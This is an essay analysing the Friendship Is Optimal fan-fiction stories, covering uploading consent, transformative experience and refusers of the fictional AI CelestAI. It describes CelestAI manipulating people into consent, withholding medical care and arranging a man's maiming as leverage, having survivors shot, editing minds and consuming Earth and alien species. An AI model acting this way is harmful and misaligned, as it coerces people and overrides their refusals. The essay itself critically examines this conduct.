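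However, even sincere, unedited gladness can mislead. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) discusses a teenage girl who has a baby and grows to love her child. She can't wish that she had waited, although waiting would have been the better decision, because her love is a response to the life she has now. Síofra is similarly attached to Thunder Steed and could hardly wish herself back in Berlin, no matter how she came to leave it.

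Síofra's approval would mean more if she had given it before she was edited. CelestAI could have shown her the list of edits and asked whether she was willing to let the resulting pony speak for her. That would have satisfied Lars's defender, who said that CelestAI should of course modify people who already approve of such changes.

If the upload killed Síofra, Lavender Rhapsody's approval is irrelevant, because she would be a new person. Like an heir, she would benefit from Síofra's death but could not forgive it on Síofra's behalf.

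### What nobody can know beforehand

Even with the full list of edits, Síofra couldn't have known what it would be like to live as a pony. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it's wonderful, but they also say you can't understand what it's like until you are one.

We usually make big decisions by imagining each outcome and asking how much we would like it. Paul argues that this fails for kinds of experience we have never had, because we can't imagine them well enough to judge how much we would like them. Some experiences also change what we care about. In her example of becoming a vampire, you would come to enjoy drinking blood, which you don't enjoy now, and it isn't obvious whether your present or future preferences should decide. Her main real-life example is having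 a first child.

Emigration is transformative in both ways. In her summary of the story, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can "even hope to truly understand such a thing", and Paul would answer that she can't. Her visits to the Equestria Experience couldn't show her what it's like to have Celestia answer a thought before she speaks it, or to want things as a pony wants them.

This alone can't invalidate her consent, or nobody could validly agree to become a parent. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, rather than whether they will enjoy it. Síofra could have answered that question without knowing how hay tastes, but she needed to know that the discovery would involve replacing most of her recorded mind.

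People facing an experience they can't imagine can also ask those who have been through it. New parents are fairly good witnesses because some of them complain. In Equestria, though, CelestAI has edited every witness and runs the world they live in. TV Tropes contributors point out that nothing stops her from also lying to uploaded people who ask about the outside world.

Lars's defender had a simple policy for such cases: never do anything they expected to reverse their preferences dramatically. Lars's critic agreed that this was a good way to avoid derangement, but thought it would sometimes rule out the better choice. The policy would have protected Síofra from CelestAI but left her in a job she hated, and it would keep many people from having children.

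## Those who refuse, and whether the emptied Earth is a horror or a utopia

Anyone who kept to that policy would turn CelestAI down, and she would ask again. People who keep refusing depend on Hanna's rule more than anyone else in these stories, because nothing else stops CelestAI from uploading them.

In "Her First Breath", Chatoyance shows nobody who has refused to upload. The only sign of such people is the compost, which they presumably buy, and the chapter leaves their fate open.

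There must still be many refusers. If the smaller of Chatoyance's two totals is right, roughly a hundred million minds live in Equestria, and created ponies far outnumber uploaded humans. Fewer than about 50 million people would then have uploaded, under 1% of humanity, so a refuser would be making the same choice as nearly everyone else. The larger total would allow most of humanity to have uploaded, but that is hard to reconcile with a Berlin where Síofra still had colleagues she disliked.

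CelestAI is already mining the rock kilometres below Europe while the remaining humans decide whether to upload. Her silvery roots extract minerals to feed billions of nodes of "computronium", matter rebuilt solely to compute. Hanna's rule covers people's brains but not the ground under their houses. Chatoyance writes that there was nothing Celestia would not do "for the minds in her keeping", which is less reassuring for people who haven't uploaded yet.

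### How the last human dies

In Iceman's story, as TV Tropes summarises it, most people emigrate and the human species dies out a few decades later. CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth to emigrate. He dies a human, and shortly afterwards she starts turning the whole planet into computing hardware.

Iceman gives only glimpses of how people live in the meantime. In one, a furious restaurant owner smashes the Pinkie Pie statue outside an Equestria Experience with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. Presumably his staff or customers had gone inside.

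CelestAI also lets a man die rather than give him medical aid. TV Tropes calls this callous, but suggests that her continued efforts to persuade him are the best strategy under game theory. Her refusal to treat him is harder to explain this way, since curing him would give her more time to persuade him. It makes sense if illness is her best means of persuasion, because a sick man who knows she will treat him only by uploading him has a strong reason to agree, and so does everyone who hears about him.

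He had already turned down the cure she offered, so she can't defend herself by saying it was better than any hospital's. A doctor who withheld antibiotics until her patient agreed to move into her house would likewise get no credit for how good the house was.

### Why a no doesn't last

Hanna's rule allows CelestAI to ask again after a refusal, even the next morning. She needs only one yes, because uploading destroys the brain. TV Tropes contributors conclude that a person who refuses can commit suicide, give in, or keep refusing every request for the rest of their life.

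Some invented numbers illustrate how much this favours her. Suppose a refuser has a constant chance $p$ of saying yes each time she asks, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance of at least one yes in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, then 100 requests give her about a 63% chance of a yes. If she asks every week, her chance passes 50% after 69 weeks and reaches about 99.5% after ten years (520 requests). Most of us would say that a person who turns down an offer 99 times out of 100 doesn't want it, yet under this rule that person almost certainly ends up in Equestria.

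If the chance is exactly zero, a person will never agree, however often she asks. Suppose one person in ten is like that and everyone else has the 1% chance. After ten years of weekly requests, about 10.5% of people remain, and 19 out of 20 of them will never agree. Refusers would seem to have grown more stubborn only because the people who could be persuaded had left.

The requests might not be independent, either, because people get irritated or come to take pride in holding out. If each refusal halved the chance of a yes the next time, her total chance of success would be only about 2%, however many times she asked. A clever persuader would therefore wait for good moments instead of asking every week.

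Time also helps her, because refusing gets harder as the world empties. People who leave early take their skills and company with them, which raises the chance that those who stay will agree to emigrate, whether or not the people leaving want it to. If the weekly chance rose from 1% to 2% halfway through the ten years, the share of people still refusing at the end would fall from about 1 in 190 to about 1 in 2,600.

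Hanna could have made a refusal binding for life, but that would also have been cruel. Somebody who refused at 20 might have good reason to reconsider at 60 with a tumour. A better rule would let people who refuse end the discussion, and only they could reopen it. Rachel, the girl who ran away from her abusive mother, walked into the centre by herself, so people do come without an invitation. CelestAI could still have made the world outside less pleasant, but she could not have kept asking people until they agreed.

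### A man who helps others go

Defoloce's "Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No", another Optimalverse story, follows a refuser almost to the end. By then, according to TV Tropes, about 55,000 humans are left on Earth, and CelestAI expects that number to fall to about 50,000 by the end of the year. Seattle is the nearest thing to a living city, and a scene there alludes to an event in "Caelum". Packs of feral dogs hunt people, and a former investment banker burns money, believing this will revive the economy.

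Greg, a former US Army soldier, works for CelestAI, escorting people who want to upload but can't reach a centre by themselves. One is a man who has nearly drunk himself to death, and another is a little girl so close to dying that she takes Greg for an angel. CelestAI guides him to supplies, sometimes using the memories of people she has uploaded, and she can switch on water and power where he needs them. She could evidently do the same for other survivors, but she helps Greg because he is useful.

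Greg won't be uploaded himself because he thinks nothing he did in Equestria would matter, whereas "Out here, I can still matter." At times he also suggests that uploading kills people, yet he believes he saves them by taking them to be uploaded. TV Tropes classes this as doublethink, but at least part of it is defensible. A dying girl has almost nothing to lose if the upload turns out to be only a copy, while Greg is healthy and would risk losing decades of life.

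When Greg asks CelestAI to be blunter, she agrees to use fewer euphemisms. She says of consent, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent." Together they get Red Pearl, a violent survivor, to emigrate. Greg mortally wounds her, and CelestAI then talks her into going to a centre. CelestAI also sends Greg to kill another dangerous survivor, which makes him furious. In Defoloce's version, then, the consent rule stops CelestAI from uploading people who refuse, but it doesn't stop her from having them shot.

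Greg's own chance of saying yes seems close to zero, so CelestAI tries to raise it. She tells him she has no more missions for him, which removes his one reason for staying, and he starts drinking heavily. She tries to have him catch an infection, but that fails. Then she offers him a last mission and warns him repeatedly that it will kill him. He goes anyway, and she lets an explosion take off his arm and part of his leg and blind him in one eye. As he bleeds, a robot in the shape of Fluttershy, one of the ponies from the series, offers him one more chance to upload. He wakes up on a beach in Equestria, so he must have accepted.

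Surgeons accept consent from bleeding patients every day, but CelestAI let Greg get blown up before asking for his. She later admits to him how far she went. He cries over his breakfast because it is his first decent one in years, and it would be hard to tell him that he should have bled to death in the road. But he would probably have lived for a good while if she had left him alone.

Even refusers who die may still appear in Equestria. CelestAI brings several dead characters partly back, presumably by building new ponies from what she knew about them and from their friends' memories. Hanna's rule wouldn't stop this, since CelestAI never touches the dead person's brain. A man could refuse all his life, and his daughter could still have breakfast with a re-creation of him every morning. If she valued it, she could even tell a father who never changed his mind that she had been right. It is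 hard to say whether this would wrong him.

### Heaven or horror

Readers disagree about whether this is terrible. Gwern writes in *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian*, a long essay on the series and its fans, that Iceman's story split its readers "rather impressively evenly" between those who saw a utopia and those who saw an especially horrifying dystopia, though this is an impression and not a survey result. The reaction Gwern gives as typical is roughly that Equestria would be hell but still better than the world we have, which fits neither camp.

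The case for utopia starts with the sick. Many of the first emigrants in Iceman's story have terminal illnesses, and TV Tropes notes that everyone who uploads gets perfect health. A pony who "dies" goes to hospital and has some pain. Pregnancy takes three months and doesn't hurt. Nobody has to be lonely, and people who would rather be alone can have a shard to themselves. CelestAI keeps a copy of all human art and grows plants that taste of meat for ponies who miss it. Celestia tells Síofra, who is at an age when most women in Berlin could no longer expect to have a first child, that she can have foals and live to hear her grandchildren's hoofsteps. Anyone who calls the emptied Earth a horror has to explain why it is worse than the real world of 2012, where about a million people died every week.

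One answer is that nobody is left outside to notice a mistake. CelestAI decides what satisfies each mind, measures whether it has worked, and has made or edited everyone who might complain. If she gets something subtly wrong, it will stay wrong for as long as the computers run. People on Earth had terrible institutions, but they could usually leave one for another, or at least read about alternatives in foreign newspapers.

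The other answer concerns the beings CelestAI never asks. After Earth she takes apart the solar system and then galaxy after galaxy. One alien species happens to fit the definition of "human" that Hanna gave her, so she brings it into Equestria. Others don't fit it, and she destroys them for material. No refuser on Earth suffers anything comparable, and the emigrants will probably never find out. I find it hard to see how a reader who takes these deaths seriously can call the whole outcome a utopia, however good life is for the ponies.

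According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for subjective reactions, some people needed to be told that Iceman's story is "supposed to be cosmic horror" and not wish-fulfilment. That fairly describes Iceman's intent, since he wrote it to draw attention to AI safety. But readers who would happily move to Equestria may have understood his warning and still prefer the offer to the lives they have.

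A 2016 post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on the site for the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting, combines the two views. Its author considers humanity absurdly lucky, because most attempts to build a godlike AI would go far worse, and here most people survive as minds recognisably descended from their old selves. But the author is also appalled that CelestAI creates thinking beings to satisfy other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical. The Transcend, the Eldraeverse's superintelligence, would gladly provide friendship and ponies too, but with "rather tighter consent rules" and ethical constraints.

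Much of the disagreement depends on what people compare Equestria with. It is clearly better than extinction, and for a lonely or dying person it is better than ordinary life. It compares badly with an AI that would cure the same diseases and leave refusers and aliens alone. Tighter consent rules would help the refusers but would not protect a pony whom CelestAI designs to enjoy mistreatment, so the post's demand for ethical constraints also matters.

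The first readers of "Caelum" had similarly mixed reactions, though they had seen only the opening chapters. One wrote that Chatoyance's CelestAI "continues to terrify", and another was frightened without knowing why. Others wanted a PonyPad. One had squealed along with Síofra on her way home and wondered whether that was wrong. Somebody called the first chapter creepy, and another reader suggested that the creepiness was left over from Iceman's story. That is plausible, since little had happened by then beyond a woman buying a game.

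### What Chatoyance was after

In her replies to those readers, Chatoyance discusses her Latin and the pause button but doesn't give a verdict on CelestAI. She comes closer to one in the narration of "Her First Breath", where she writes that Celestia loved all the minds she held, "if love is the act of caring for the needs" and safety of others whom one considers more important than oneself. The "if" leaves room for a reader who thinks love also requires feeling something.

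She was more direct about one of her Conversion Bureau stories, "The Taste of Grass". In a comment that TV Tropes quotes, she said that her stories confront humans with "the greatest terror of all", which is getting exactly what they pray for. They get an eternal land of kindness under wise, parental rulers, where nobody feels driven to fight, acquire or conquer any more.

This fits "Caelum" well in some respects. The title means that heaven is terrifying, and Síofra ends her first day with a goddess tucking her in. But CelestAI doesn't rid anyone of greed or aggression unless they want that. Lars goes on drinking after he reaches Equestria. The heaven in Chatoyance's comment makes people better, but CelestAI's gives them what they value, which presumably includes conquest for those who value it.

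### The same ending without the rule

In the Conversion Bureau stories, as TV Tropes describes them, Equestria is a real place that appears in the sea and spreads. Its magic kills humans, who will have nowhere left to live within a few years. Princess Celestia opens bureaus where they can become ponies. According to *The Conversion Bureau*, an entry in the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, humans may choose whether to convert, but the change is permanent and those who refuse face a slow and certain death.

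In that setting, a group called Ponification for Earth's Rebirth attacks humans and transforms them against their will, and its members are the heroes of one of Chatoyance's stories. In another, *The Reasonably Adamant Down With Celestia Newfoal Society*, several new ponies resent what happened to them, including one who was transformed in her sleep. They change their minds by the end, and Chatoyance portrays them more kindly only after they do. Many readers thought the ponies had been right to complain.

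CelestAI could never do that to a sleeping woman. She would have to wake the woman and get her consent, and if the woman refused until she died, CelestAI would have lost her. This difference probably explains much of the time Chatoyance spends on Síofra's hesitation, which would not have mattered if Celestia could have taken her without asking.

For people who hold out, the two settings are more alike than the rule suggests. In both, the human world ends whether or not they agree, and the ruler who offers them a way out also helps close off the alternatives. The Conversion Bureau's humans at least know roughly how long they have, but CelestAI's refusers have no deadline, so they can put off the decision year after year while their neighbours leave.
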